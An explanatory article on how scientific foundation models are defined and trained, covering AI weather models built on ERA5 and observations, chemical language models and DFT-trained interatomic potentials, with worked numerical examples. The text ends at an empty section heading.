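# Foundation models for science: training data, computing power and who can build them

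## What is a scientific foundation model, and what goes into training one?

A scientific foundation model is a large neural network that researchers train once on broad data from one field of science, such as chemistry or meteorology, and then adapt to many tasks in that field. One example, Prithvi from NASA and IBM, learned from raw satellite images. *BioAnalyst* (2025), a paper on a similar model for biodiversity, reports that Prithvi can map floods, outline wildfire scars, tell crops apart and fill in the parts of an image that clouds hide.

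A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. The chain contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs are useful. A model's size is its number of parameters. Microsoft's weather model Aurora has 1.3 billion, and ORBIT, a climate model from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, has up to 113 billion.

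The older approach is to train a separate model for each task, such as one network for floods and another for crops, on examples labelled with the known answers. These labels are expensive. Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026) write in *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks* that most decisions in chemical research rest on fewer than 100 measurements, which may take years to collect. Labels for one task also may not serve another, as solubility measurements do not provide labels for enzyme inhibition. Developers of foundation models hope that broad training will reduce the number of labels each new task needs.

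On a single task, with the same limit on model size, the best possible foundation model cannot beat the best possible task-specific one, as *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) sets out formally. But 60 labels are too few to train anything close to the best possible task-specific model, so broad training can help.

General-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, are broader still. Their developers train them on text and other data from all subjects, and users can often give them a new task by describing it. In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) distinguish these from domain-specific models, which excel at a subset of tasks. Their example of a domain-specific model is the interatomic potential, which predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the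 forces on them.

### One training step

Take a network with a single parameter, θ, that multiplies its input by θ. With θ = 3 and an input of 2, the prediction is 6. Suppose the right answer is 10. The loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is, equals (6 − 10)² = 16 under the common squared-error rule. Calculus gives the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as θ changes: 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger θ would lower the loss. The training program therefore updates the parameter:

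θ(new) = θ − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number the developers choose. With η = 0.05, θ becomes 3.8, the next prediction is 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76.

A weather model goes through the same cycle of input, prediction, loss and update with far more numbers. Roy, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Foundation Model for the Martian Atmosphere*, describe the usual design for Earth before they propose one for Mars. The input is the state of the whole atmosphere at two consecutive times, and the output is the state at the next:

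x̂(t+1) = f(x(t), x(t−1))

A state typically holds five or six variables, such as wind and temperature, at about 13 heights, plus a few more at the surface. At full resolution the grid has about a million points, so one state contains about 70 million numbers. The loss is a weighted average of the squared errors in all of these numbers, and the developers set the weights. Training usually takes about 300,000 steps on 16 to 32 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI arithmetic. Each GPU handles one example per step, and the program combines the gradients from all the GPUs before updating the parameters.

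### Pre-training, fine-tuning and labels

Pre-training runs this cycle over the broad dataset, starting from random parameters. Fine-tuning runs it again on a smaller dataset for one task, starting from the pre-trained parameters. Developers often freeze most of the network at this stage and adjust only its last layers. Many users of medical image models leave the network unchanged. According to *BioFuse*, a paper on combining such models, they commonly use the pre-trained network to turn each image into a list of numbers and then train a separate classifier on those lists.

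Training can be done with or without labels. In SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text, aspirin is CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O. In labelled (or supervised) training, the input is that string and the label is a property that someone has measured, such as how much aspirin dissolves in water.

In self-supervised training, the program hides part of a molecule's text string, say the first O, and the model assigns a probability to each symbol that could go there. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right symbol. It is about 0.1 if the model gave O a 90% chance and 4.6 if it gave O a 1% chance. This method needs no laboratory measurements, so any list of known molecules will do. Other versions hide everything after a given point, or train the model to treat two spellings of the same molecule as similar and two different molecules as dissimilar.

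Pre-training is not always self-supervised. Alampara and colleagues point out that developers usually pre-train interatomic potentials on labels, namely energies and forces from physics calculations, mostly by density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum method. Weather models fall between supervised and self-supervised training. They learn to predict the next state in the same archive, so nobody has to annotate the data, but they are still learning one defined task.

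A fine-tuned model's quality depends partly on its pre-training. *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026) tested this for battery electrolytes by giving several pre-trained interatomic potentials the same fine-tuning data and procedure. The stronger starting models transferred better to related electrolytes. Pre-training on OMat24, a dataset rich in inorganic materials, helped even though OMat24 contains no molecules, so the benefit cannot have come from similar structures in the pre-training data.

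### Counting size and cost

Most of these models are transformers, networks that split the input into units called tokens and compute how the tokens relate to one another. A token may be a fragment of a word, a patch of a weather map or one event in a patient's history. Developers choose how to split the input. For example, they can divide the text string that represents a molecule into single characters or larger chemical groups. They also measure the size of datasets in tokens. In ChemPile, a large open collection of chemistry data, the biggest dataset has 5.8 billion tokens and the smallest, on hydrogen storage materials, has 1,935.

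An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Weather archives are short enough that models go through them many times. A 39-year record with one atmospheric state every six hours contains about 57,000 examples. At 16 examples per step, 300,000 training steps amount to 84 epochs.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the computing used in training is measured in total FLOPs. A common rule of thumb for transformers is six FLOPs per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the gradient. Training a model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. An exaflop supercomputer, which does 10¹⁸ FLOPs a second, would need 100 minutes at full speed, but real training runs reach only a fraction of that.

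Papers also report processor-hours. For example, 32 GPUs running for ten days use 7,680 GPU-hours. Processor-hours are closer to what a laboratory pays for, but they are hard to compare across years because a new chip does much more arithmetic in an hour than an old one.

### Three routes

A group can train a scientific foundation model from scratch on data from its field. Chemists did this with ChemBERTa and MoLFormer, because molecular structures are plentiful even where measurements are not. Training from scratch gives the group the most control over the data and design, but it has to assemble the whole dataset and pay for all of the pre-training.

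Developers can also take a general-purpose model and train it further. According to *Chem-R* (2025), the chemistry models ether0 and ChemDFM-R were made this way, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it text to copy. The shortage of specialised data is a bottleneck here too. *Chem-R* largely attributes chemistry's lag behind mathematics and coding to this shortage, and addresses it by generating artificial worked examples of chemical reasoning.

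The remaining route is to prompt an existing general-purpose model without producing a new one. Ostarkov and colleagues drew 100 molecules at random from each of six standard test sets. For each set, they gave GPT-6 Astra and two rival models the structures and known values of 60 molecules, then asked for the values of the other 40. The models' parameters stayed fixed, and the 60 known values appeared only in the prompt. This approach takes little work to set up, but it scales badly because the model's reasoning grows with the number of examples and may exceed the limit on output length, whereas a fine-tuned predictor can process molecules in large batches.

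### Where the data come from

Scientific foundation models are trained on four kinds of data. Observations are instrument measurements, made mainly by space agencies, weather services and laboratories. Reconstructions use a physical model to fill the gaps between observations. The best known is ERA5, a record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Simulations solve the equations of physics on a computer, and national laboratories, universities and companies run them. Records of people, such as scans, heart traces and notes, come from hospitals and health systems, which make them mostly for treatment rather than research.

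Mars illustrates how reconstructions, observations and simulations differ. Roy and colleagues describe a reconstruction, OpenMARS, that gives a full set of variables at every grid point, but its cells are about 300 km wide at the equator and its longest continuous run covers eight Martian years. Satellite observations resolve 5 to 10 km, but they cover irregular places and times and have biases that differ by instrument. A simulation can in principle cover any place and period, but one Martian day at 54 km resolution takes about 34 hours to compute. Roy and colleagues also warn that a model trained on a reconstruction learns the reconstruction's behaviour, and that the reconstruction's flaws limit the model's accuracy, which applies equally on Earth.

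Data scarcity also differs by field. At a March 2026 panel in Paris, summarised in SCOPE's *Foundation Models for Science* (2026), the physicist Gregor Kasieczka said that physics has plenty of data and lacks only data on rare events. Gael Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, replied that medicine does have a shortage, which is expensive to fix, and that covering the range of cases matters more there than volume.

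The table shows a typical pre-training example in each of four fields.

| Field | Input | Output the model must produce | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Two consecutive states of the global atmosphere | The next state | The same archive |
| Molecules and materials | A set of atoms and their positions | Their energy and the force on each atom | A quantum calculation |
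| Land surface | A satellite image with some patches hidden | The hidden patches | The original image |
| Medicine | A scan with some regions hidden | The hidden regions | The original scan |

### The National Academies' definition and obstacles

The US National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), written to advise the Department of Energy, defines foundation models as large neural networks, trained on vast and varied data, that can learn new representations through fine-tuning on additional data. It lists eight characteristics, including self-supervised pre-training, adaptability, the ability to handle several kinds of input, and "massive scale", meaning trillions of data points and trillions of parameters.

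The first obstacle to training a scientific foundation model is the data. The National Academies write that methods for text and images transfer poorly to simulations, because one simulated field can hold millions to trillions of values and has to obey physical laws that standard networks do not enforce. By comparison, a language model typically represents a token as 768 or 1,024 numbers, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science*. Large simulation samples fill a processor's memory, so each training step can use only a few, and a training set may contain just a few thousand detailed simulations.

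The committee also points to the lack of standard datasets, the energy used in training, and fine-tuning that is expensive and breaks down when the simulation grid changes. Conventional simulation codes have established methods for checking that the program is correct and matches reality, and for estimating the uncertainty of its results. The committee found no equivalent for foundation models. It supports using them now for exploratory science and advice, but not yet for control or licensing. Working with companies adds another problem because outsiders often cannot inspect a commercial model's parameters or training data.

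### A disputed label

The committee notes that definitions vary between communities, and its own fits large language models better than most scientific models. Aurora, with 1.3 billion parameters, is about a thousand times too small to meet it. The Paris panellists mostly preferred to define a foundation model by how people use it, as one that others can reuse and adapt across a broad range of tasks. Pete Beckman, a computer scientist on the panel, stressed cost, describing it as a model that its users could not afford to retrain. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) combines both ideas, counting a model only if it took heavy investment to build and is cheap to adapt. Of 2,100 candidate systems, 1,629 qualified.

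Choi and colleagues say that researchers in computational science apply the label "foundation model" "often without sufficient justification". They would reserve it for models that handle new problems, geometries and physical conditions without retraining from scratch or a change of structure. Several well-known networks fall short of this standard. For example, a pre-trained Fourier Neural Operator, a network that learns to solve physical equations, transfers to new equations only within a narrow range and after fine-tuning that takes a lot of computing. The criteria are so strict that Choi and colleagues leave open whether any existing model meets them. They also have an interest in how the criteria are set, because the same paper presents a method they designed to meet them.

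In weather, the label "foundation model" has spread to models that do only one task. Roy and colleagues recall that people sometimes called forecasting networks foundation models simply because they were large and took a lot of computing to train. Aurora is not a single-task model, since its developers fine-tuned it for several different forecasting tasks.

In medicine, the dispute is over whether pre-training must use unlabeled data. *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, a perspective on heart recordings, argues that a common definition requiring "unlabeled" data is too broad and that the word "unlabeled" is unclear. It argues that a model trained with labels for one diagnosis can still generalise to many others if the recordings vary enough. On that view, whether a model counts as a foundation model depends on what it can do after training, and the evidence is a list of tasks on which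 people have tested it.

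## How are weather models trained, and on what data?

Most AI weather models are trained on the same dataset, ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that meteorologists call a reanalysis. The European Union (EU) pays the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an organisation supported by 35 countries, to produce ERA5 for the EU's Copernicus Climate Change Service.

### How a reanalysis works

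At any moment, instruments measure only a small part of the atmosphere. Forecasting centres fill the gaps by data assimilation, which combines measurements with a physical model. ECMWF does this every 12 hours by computing the atmospheric state that best fits both its previous forecast and the new observations. This estimate, called an analysis, is the starting point of the next forecast.

Suppose the previous forecast gives 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer reads 13 °C with a typical error of 2 °C. The best combination weights each value by one over its squared error, so the forecast counts four times as much as the thermometer and the result is (4 × 10 + 13) / 5 = 10.6 °C. The real calculation blends tens of millions of observations with the forecast, according to *FuXiWeather2* (2026), a paper on an AI forecasting system. Each measurement also corrects the forecast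 for other variables and nearby places.

A reanalysis repeats this procedure over past decades with a single version of the physical model. For ERA5, ECMWF uses the version that produced its daily forecasts from March to November 2016. Since a reanalysis has no forecast deadline, ECMWF can wait for late measurements and use corrected versions of old ones. ERA5 covers every hour since January 1940 on a 31 km grid, with 137 levels from the surface to about 80 km. ECMWF adds each day's data five days later.

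The quality of ERA5 varies over time. According to the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*, only surface observations were available in the early 1940s, mostly from the northern hemisphere, and satellite observations became plentiful only at the end of the 1970s. Training sets therefore often start in 1979. Where observations are sparse, ERA5 mostly reflects its physical model. Networks trained on ERA5 also pick up its known errors. For example, the surface of Arctic sea ice is about 5 °C too warm in winter, and near-surface winds jump slightly at 10:00 and 22:00 UTC because of the 12-hour assimilation windows.

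ERA5 is free, and since July 2025 ECMWF has released it under a Creative Commons licence instead of the Copernicus programme's own. Anyone may use, adapt and redistribute the data if they give credit, according to Purdue RCAC, a university computing centre that keeps a copy for its researchers. A group can therefore train a weather model without owning satellites or a physical forecasting system. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) say in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* that many of the first AI weather models used reanalyses because the data were accessible, continuous and physically consistent.

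An early success was *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), a Google DeepMind network trained on reanalysis data. It beat the most accurate operational single-forecast system on 90% of 1,380 test targets.

ECMWF expects to publish the first data from ERA6, the replacement for ERA5, towards the end of 2027, according to *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues. This first release will cover 2007 onwards. ERA6's 14 km grid will have roughly five times as many points on each level as ERA5's. Early results suggest that the finer grid improves the record of strong winds. When Storm Egon reached France in January 2017, instruments recorded a maximum gust of 40.6 m/s, compared with 32.7 m/s in ERA5 and 38.7 m/s in ERA6.

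### The size of one example

Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, trained a fairly plain transformer on ERA5. They used 71 variables, counting temperature at each height as a separate variable. The grid has a point every 0.25 degrees, which gives 721 rows from pole to pole and 1,440 points around the globe. One atmospheric state therefore contains

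71 × 721 × 1,440 = 73,715,040 numbers

At 4 bytes per value, one state takes up about 295 MB. A training example needs two states, the input and the correct output, which together take up about 590 MB. Subramanian and colleagues process 16 examples per training step, so each step uses more than 9 GB of data.

They put the number of hourly states from 1979 to 2022 at around 350,000, although those 44 years contain about 386,000 hours. They trained on 1979 to 2016, about 333,000 states, and kept 2017 for checking progress and 2020 for the final test. The training years take up about 98 TB, or about 16 TB with only one state every six hours.

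### Predicting six hours ahead

The training program first rescales each variable by subtracting its average over the training years and dividing by its standard deviation. In standard units, air pressure at sea level is around 100,000 and humidity is often below 0.01, so without rescaling the loss would mostly measure errors in pressure.

The model then cuts the map into patches of 4 × 4 grid points. Each patch holds 16 × 71 = 1,136 numbers and becomes one token, so one state gives about 65,000 tokens. Comparing every token with every other would take too much computing, so Subramanian and colleagues use a Swin transformer, which compares tokens only within small windows of the map. Every second layer shifts the windows so that information can pass between them. The windows also wrap around the left and right edges of the map, which meet on the globe.

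The network receives a single past state and predicts the state six hours later. The loss is a plain average of the squared errors, with no extra weight for particular variables.

To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own prediction as the next input:

û(6 h) = F(u(0 h))
û(12 h) = F(û(6 h))

Here F is the network, u is a state from the data and û is a predicted state. A ten-day forecast takes 40 such steps.

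Training on single steps does not prepare a model to handle errors in its own predictions. During pre-training, the input always comes from ERA5, but in a forecast, every input after the first is a prediction and contains errors that the training inputs never had. These errors can grow from step to step.

Developers respond by fine-tuning over several steps. The program runs the model several times in a row, compares each prediction with ERA5, and computes the gradient through the whole chain, so the parameter updates also make later steps more accurate. This takes far more memory than single-step training because the program must store the intermediate results of every step. Developers therefore usually do it briefly, near the end of training. Lam and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast over 2 to 12 steps. Subramanian and colleagues used four steps, and only in the last 5% of training, while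 they lowered the learning rate to zero. The error over 36 hours fell at every training length they tried.

Another way to limit the build-up of errors is to take fewer steps. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) adapts an ECMWF model to forecast up to six weeks ahead by lengthening the step to 24 hours, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps instead of 168. The model's probability forecasts for weeks two to six match those of ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and each forecast uses about 200 times less energy.

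### Why forecasts blur

Squared-error training favors forecasts near the average of the possible outcomes, a side effect that gets worse with longer forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass over town A or town B, and town A will have winds of 30 m/s if the storm comes and 10 m/s if it does not. A forecast of 30 m/s for town A is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 m/s the other half, so its average squared error is (0 + 400) / 2 = 200. A forecast of 10 m/s has the same average squared error. A forecast of 20 m/s is always wrong by 10 m/s, but its average squared error is only 100.

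The model therefore does best by predicting 20 m/s for both towns, which will not happen in either. Over a whole map, this smooths out storms, fronts and other small features whose position is uncertain. Uncertainty grows with time, so forecasts for later days are blurrier. Fine-tuning over several steps adds to the blurring because it trains the model for accuracy further ahead. Subramanian and colleagues found that much of the reduction in average error from this fine-tuning came from smoother forecasts.

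One remedy is to change how the loss treats fine detail. Ordinary squared error penalises a sharp storm forecast in slightly the wrong place twice, once where the storm should be and once where the model put it. An adjusted version scores the amount of fine detail separately from its position. Subramanian and colleagues switched to it for the last part of training. The average error hardly changed, and the fine detail in humidity about 3 km up closely matched ERA5. The model still produced only one forecast, with no indication of how likely it was.

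Other developers train the model to produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together represent the range of possible weather. The usual loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here y is the observed outcome, and X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. The first term rewards forecasts close to the outcome, and the second rewards forecasts that differ from one another.

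In the storm example, if every forecast is 20 m/s, the first term is 10, the second is 0 and the score is 10. If half the forecasts are 30 m/s and half are 10 m/s, the first term is still 10. Two forecasts drawn at random differ by 20 m/s half the time, so their average difference is 10 m/s. The second term is half of that, which lowers the score to 5. Lower is better, so the model does best by predicting both possibilities at full strength.

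Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) use this loss in *WeatherNext 3* to train a Google DeepMind model that produces 64 forecasts of 15 days each. The forecasts differ because the network receives different random numbers for each one. Training matches the spread of the forecasts to the model's errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather, so the spread comes out too narrow. Rasp and colleagues widen it by switching off random parts of the network in each forecast.

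A diffusion model is trained by adding random noise to the next state of the atmosphere and having the network learn to remove it, given the current state. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over several passes. Each sample of starting noise leads to one possible outcome in fine detail, and many such outcomes make an ensemble. The drawback is that every time step takes several passes through the network. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, that beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at medium range and stayed stable for 90 days. The paper reports that GenCast, an earlier diffusion model from Google DeepMind, becomes unstable after about two weeks at the same resolution.

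### From forecasting models to foundation models

GraphCast uses one kind of data for one task, but Microsoft designed Aurora to be adapted to several tasks and so chose different data. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) describes pre-training Aurora on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, over twice the length of the ERA5 record since 1979. The data include forecasts and climate simulations as well as reanalysis. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for separate tasks, including forecasting air pollution and ocean waves, for which the available records are much shorter.

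Other groups have since adapted Aurora to new tasks, so it also fits the Paris panellists' definition. *FlowDA* (2026) fine-tunes it for data assimilation, which means estimating the present state of the atmosphere from observations instead of forecasting the next one. One version trains 37 million parameters, under 3% of Aurora's total, and leaves the rest fixed. Another retrains all 113 million parameters of a smaller Aurora model.

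Aurora's design assumes complete maps, but clouds hide parts of satellite images, and weather stations measure only scattered points. Ozdemir, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Earth System Foundation Model (ESFM)*, extended the design to handle incomplete data. ESFM is a fully open model from a group of Swiss research institutions. Its training data include ERA5, climate simulations, satellite data and station readings.

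The main changes are in how ESFM turns data into tokens. Each variable has its own tokens, so developers can train on different sets of variables and add new ones without rebuilding the model. Where a patch has no data, the model inserts a "missing" token, whose values it learns in training. Separate components take in station data and gridded maps, and also record where and when each measurement was made. Another attention step relates the variables at the same place to one another, so known temperature and pressure can help fill in missing humidity.

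According to EPFL's *New AI closes data gaps and shows how extreme weather emerges* (2026), ESFM can forecast from satellite images with only about 3% of their pixels. In a test on Super Typhoon Doksuri, a 2023 storm outside its training data, it accurately forecast the storm's strength and position over several days. The developers ran these tests themselves, and one storm is little evidence of how well ESFM forecasts others.

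The released versions of ESFM are also less general than its design. According to its model card, the ensemble version, which has about 115 million parameters, is not meant for incomplete inputs. The team spent 20 hours on 16 GPUs fine-tuning it from a model trained on complete ERA5 maps. At longer ranges it is less accurate than the ensembles that weather centres run. To save computing, it averages its eight forecasts after each step and starts the next step from the average, which reduces its long-range accuracy.

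WeatherNext 3 also learns from satellite images, station readings and cyclone records, but its developers use all of these data to improve weather forecasts, so the mix of data alone does not make it a foundation model.

### What still depends on weather agencies

AI weather models depend on agencies for their starting states as well as their training data. Most still begin each forecast from an analysis, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). The AI model replaces the forecasting step of the traditional system, but an agency still has to collect observations and run data assimilation with a physical model.

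This arrangement causes delays. Agencies produce global analyses every six hours and include observations from up to three hours after the nominal time. Producing and publishing an analysis takes about three more hours. Rasp and colleagues calculate that the newest available analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old.

WeatherNext 3 reduces the delay by using images from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and send new pictures constantly. At 14:00 UTC, for example, the latest images date from 13:00 and the latest ECMWF analysis from 06:00. The model takes in the satellite images from 08:00 to 13:00 and ECMWF's forecast for 08:00, which is made from the 06:00 analysis. It can therefore issue a new forecast every hour, though it still needs ECMWF's analysis. The gain is largest in the first hours of the forecast and for fast-changing variables such as rain.

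Developers also have to adapt when weather agencies update their models. ERA5 comes from a 2016 version of ECMWF's model, while forecasts start from analyses made with the current version, which has a finer grid and different biases. Developers usually train on ERA5 and then fine-tune on recent operational analyses, as ECMWF did for AIFS-SUBS. When ECMWF upgraded its system in May 2026, Rasp and colleagues added test data from the new version, going back to January, to give WeatherNext 3 more examples of it.

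These analyses have become easier to access. In October 2025 ECMWF (2025) opened its whole real-time catalogue under a Creative Commons licence. Users can download a 25 km version for free, and ECMWF planned to add 9 km forecasts with a two-hour delay later in 2026. Users may still have to pay for delivery of the full catalogue.

### Training directly on observations

Several groups are trying to do without the agencies' analyses altogether, for example by having an AI model do the data assimilation and produce the starting state. These states have been much less accurate than the analyses. According to *FuXiWeather2*, the best ones have errors about as large as those of a 36-hour operational forecast, so a forecast starting from them is already a day and a half behind. Most of these systems also learn from reanalysis, so they share its biases. *FuXiWeather2* trains on both raw observations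 and reanalysis to correct some of those biases.

ECMWF's GraphDOP uses satellite, station and other measurements instead of reanalysis. It takes in 12 hours of measurements and predicts those of the next 12 hours, in four blocks of three hours. For longer forecasts, it feeds its predicted measurements back in. Once trained, it can also predict what an instrument would record in places without one, which is how it produces complete maps.

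Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared GraphDOP with the IFS for June 2022 in *AI-DOP*, scoring both against direct measurements. For northern temperatures two metres above the ground, GraphDOP's error started at 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for the IFS, and stayed lower until the fourth day. Its surface winds were more accurate for all ten days. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the IFS was more accurate.

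The comparison somewhat favors GraphDOP because the IFS ran at GraphDOP's resolution, which is coarser than the IFS's normal one. GraphDOP's errors are larger in winter, which the ECMWF team attributes partly to a lack of winter measurements, such as those of snow. The IFS, a physical model, is still more accurate higher in the atmosphere, where the results matter most for forecasts beyond a few days.

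Some short-range models for well-observed regions learn only from observations. Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft built ObsCast, which forecasts near-surface weather over the United States and Europe up to 18 hours ahead on a grid of about 5 km. They first train one network to produce complete maps from satellite, radar and station data, using station readings as the targets. A second network then learns to forecast those maps from raw observations. Neither network uses output from a physical model.

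Over the United States, ObsCast had lower errors than the US weather service's high-resolution physical model for most variables and forecast lengths, including at stations that Zhao and colleagues had left out of training. The physical model was slightly better for temperature beyond 14 hours, and ObsCast's advantage for rain lasted four to eight hours. ObsCast compared worst with the physical model along the Canadian border, probably because it has little information about weather arriving from outside its region.

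| Model | Training data | Starting point of a forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | ERA5 | An agency's analysis | Global, 10 days |
| WeatherNext 3 | ERA5, ECMWF analyses, satellite, station and cyclone data | ECMWF analyses and satellite images | Global, 15 days |
| GraphDOP | Observations only | 12 hours of observations | Global, 10 days |
| ObsCast | Observations only | 6 hours of observations | US and Europe, 18 hours |

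Both regions have dense networks of stations and radars, unlike much of the world. When Rasp and colleagues trained part of WeatherNext 3 on station readings, its predictions had strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans, where stations are rare. To correct the biases, they added 2,000 artificial stations at random places for every hour of training, with readings taken from ERA5 and ECMWF's operational data. This greatly reduced the biases without making predictions at real stations less accurate.

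## How are models of molecules and materials trained, and what do their data cost?

Public databases list over a billion molecules for free, but someone still has to measure or calculate how each one behaves, whereas developers of weather models get both inputs and target outputs from one free archive. Chemical language models, such as ChemBERTa and MoLFormer, learn from the molecules' structures alone and need measurements only for fine-tuning. Interatomic potentials learn from quantum calculations, which take a great deal of computing.

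### Learning from structures alone

The dataset behind *ChemBERTa* (2020) holds 77 million SMILES strings from PubChem, a free public database of chemical structures. A molecule can have many valid SMILES spellings (ethanol can be CCO, OCC or C(O)C), so the developers first converted every string to a standard form. Training uses the fill-in method from the aspirin example, with 15% of the tokens in each string hidden. The developers trained on up to 10 million of the strings, and on that largest set they stopped after three epochs (passes through the data) instead of ten because of overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones.

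Later models used more molecules. IBM's MoLFormer was trained on 1.1 billion molecules from PubChem and ZINC, a database of compounds that chemists can buy, according to *Improving Molecular Properties Prediction Through Latent Space Fusion* (2023). Its developers capped the input at 202 tokens, a limit that 99.4% of the molecules meet. The version that IBM offers for download was trained on only 100 million molecules and has 44 million parameters, *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) reports. ChemBERTa-3, released in 2026, has 92 million parameters. Both have far fewer parameters than Aurora.

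Other models represent a molecule as a graph, a list of its atoms and the bonds between them. The training program can then hide atoms or bonds instead of symbols. MolE, a graph model, was pre-trained on about 842 million molecules, according to *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026).

Some labels, such as molecular weight, cost almost nothing because the free program RDKit can calculate them from a molecule's text string. *ChemBERTa-2* (2022) compared two kinds of pre-training on the same 77 million molecules. One model filled in hidden tokens, and the other predicted 200 RDKit properties at once. Pre-training on properties generally leads to better results on later tasks, according to *Chemical Language Models for Natural Products* (2026).

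The same paper found a flaw in how ChemBERTa-2 splits SMILES strings. SMILES uses the symbols [C@H] and [C@@H] to tell apart mirror-image forms of a molecule, which can have very different effects in the body. ChemBERTa-2 turns both symbols into a plain C, so it must give both forms the same prediction, however much data it has seen.

The benefit of pre-training varies by task. *Large-Scale Chemical Language Representations Capture Molecular Structure and Properties* (2021) compares the largest MoLFormer model with a random forest, an older method without pre-training, on six standard tests. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. MoLFormer scored higher on all six tests. It scored 94 against 71 for predicting whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain, but only 69.0 against 68.4 for predicting side effects.

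Part of the benefit of pre-training may have little to do with chemistry. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) first trained a transformer on computer-generated fill-in puzzles that contained no molecules, then on SMILES strings. The puzzles improved property prediction even when chemical pre-training followed.

### What density functional theory computes

A SMILES string lists a molecule's atoms and bonds but not the distances between atoms, so it isn't enough to simulate how the molecule moves. A simulation needs the force on every atom at each time step, and those forces depend on the electrons.

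Nuclei are heavy and slow compared with electrons, so chemists hold the nuclei still and look for the lowest-energy arrangement of electrons. An exact answer requires the wavefunction, which depends on the positions of all the electrons. Benzene has 42 electrons, so its wavefunction depends on 126 coordinates, three for each electron. A table of it with only ten values per coordinate would need 10¹²⁶ entries.

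Density functional theory (DFT) works with the electron density instead, which is the amount of electron charge at each point in space and depends on three coordinates. It writes the energy as a sum:

E = kinetic energy + attraction to the nuclei + repulsion within the electron cloud + exchange-correlation energy

The repulsion between the nuclei is a simple addition. The last term covers everything the others leave out, such as the way electrons avoid one another. In principle the density determines it exactly, but nobody knows the formula, so chemists use approximations called functionals. PBE takes little computation and is common for solid materials. ωB97M-V, which is used for molecules, is more accurate but takes more computation.

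A DFT program starts from a guess at the density. It computes the electric field that this density produces, works out how each electron would spread out in that field, and adds up the results to get a new density. It repeats these steps until the density stops changing.

The amount of computation rises steeply with the size of the structure because every electron's distribution, or orbital, has to be consistent with every other one. With N electrons there are about N² pairs of orbitals to compare, and the number of values that describe each orbital also grows with N, so the work grows roughly as N³. Doubling the size of a structure takes about eight times as much computation, and a 350-atom structure takes about 7³ = 343 times as much as a 50-atom one of similar composition.

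The force on an atom is how steeply the energy falls as the atom moves. If moving an atom 0.01 Å to the right lowers the energy by 0.02 kcal/mol, the force is 2 kcal/mol per Å to the right. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) Finding the forces by nudging each atom in three directions would take 150 extra calculations for a 50-atom structure. DFT programs don't need these. Once the density has settled at the lowest energy, small changes in it have almost no effect on the energy, so the program can compute all the forces from that one density. A single calculation on 50 atoms gives 151 labels, made up of one energy and 150 force components, three per atom.

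### Training a potential on energies and forces

An interatomic potential takes the same input as DFT, the elements and their positions, and predicts the energy directly. Most are graph networks that add up one energy contribution per atom. Each contribution depends on the atom's neighbours within about 6 Å, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba et al., 2025), which describes a family of potentials from Meta, reports that they take less than a second for calculations that take hours with DFT. The training loss is a weighted sum of the errors in energy and in forces.

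A network can output the forces on atoms directly or compute them from the slope of its predicted energy. Direct output is faster, but the forces may not match the slope of any energy, so atoms in a simulation can gain or lose energy without a physical cause. Computing the slope guarantees a match but takes a second pass through the network.

Wood and colleagues use both methods in turn. They pre-train with direct forces and 16-bit numbers, which is fast but would leave the model 20 to 50% less accurate if they stopped there. They then remove the force output and fine-tune on slopes with 32-bit numbers. This second stage recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy after going through less than 1% of the data.

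### Open Molecules 2025

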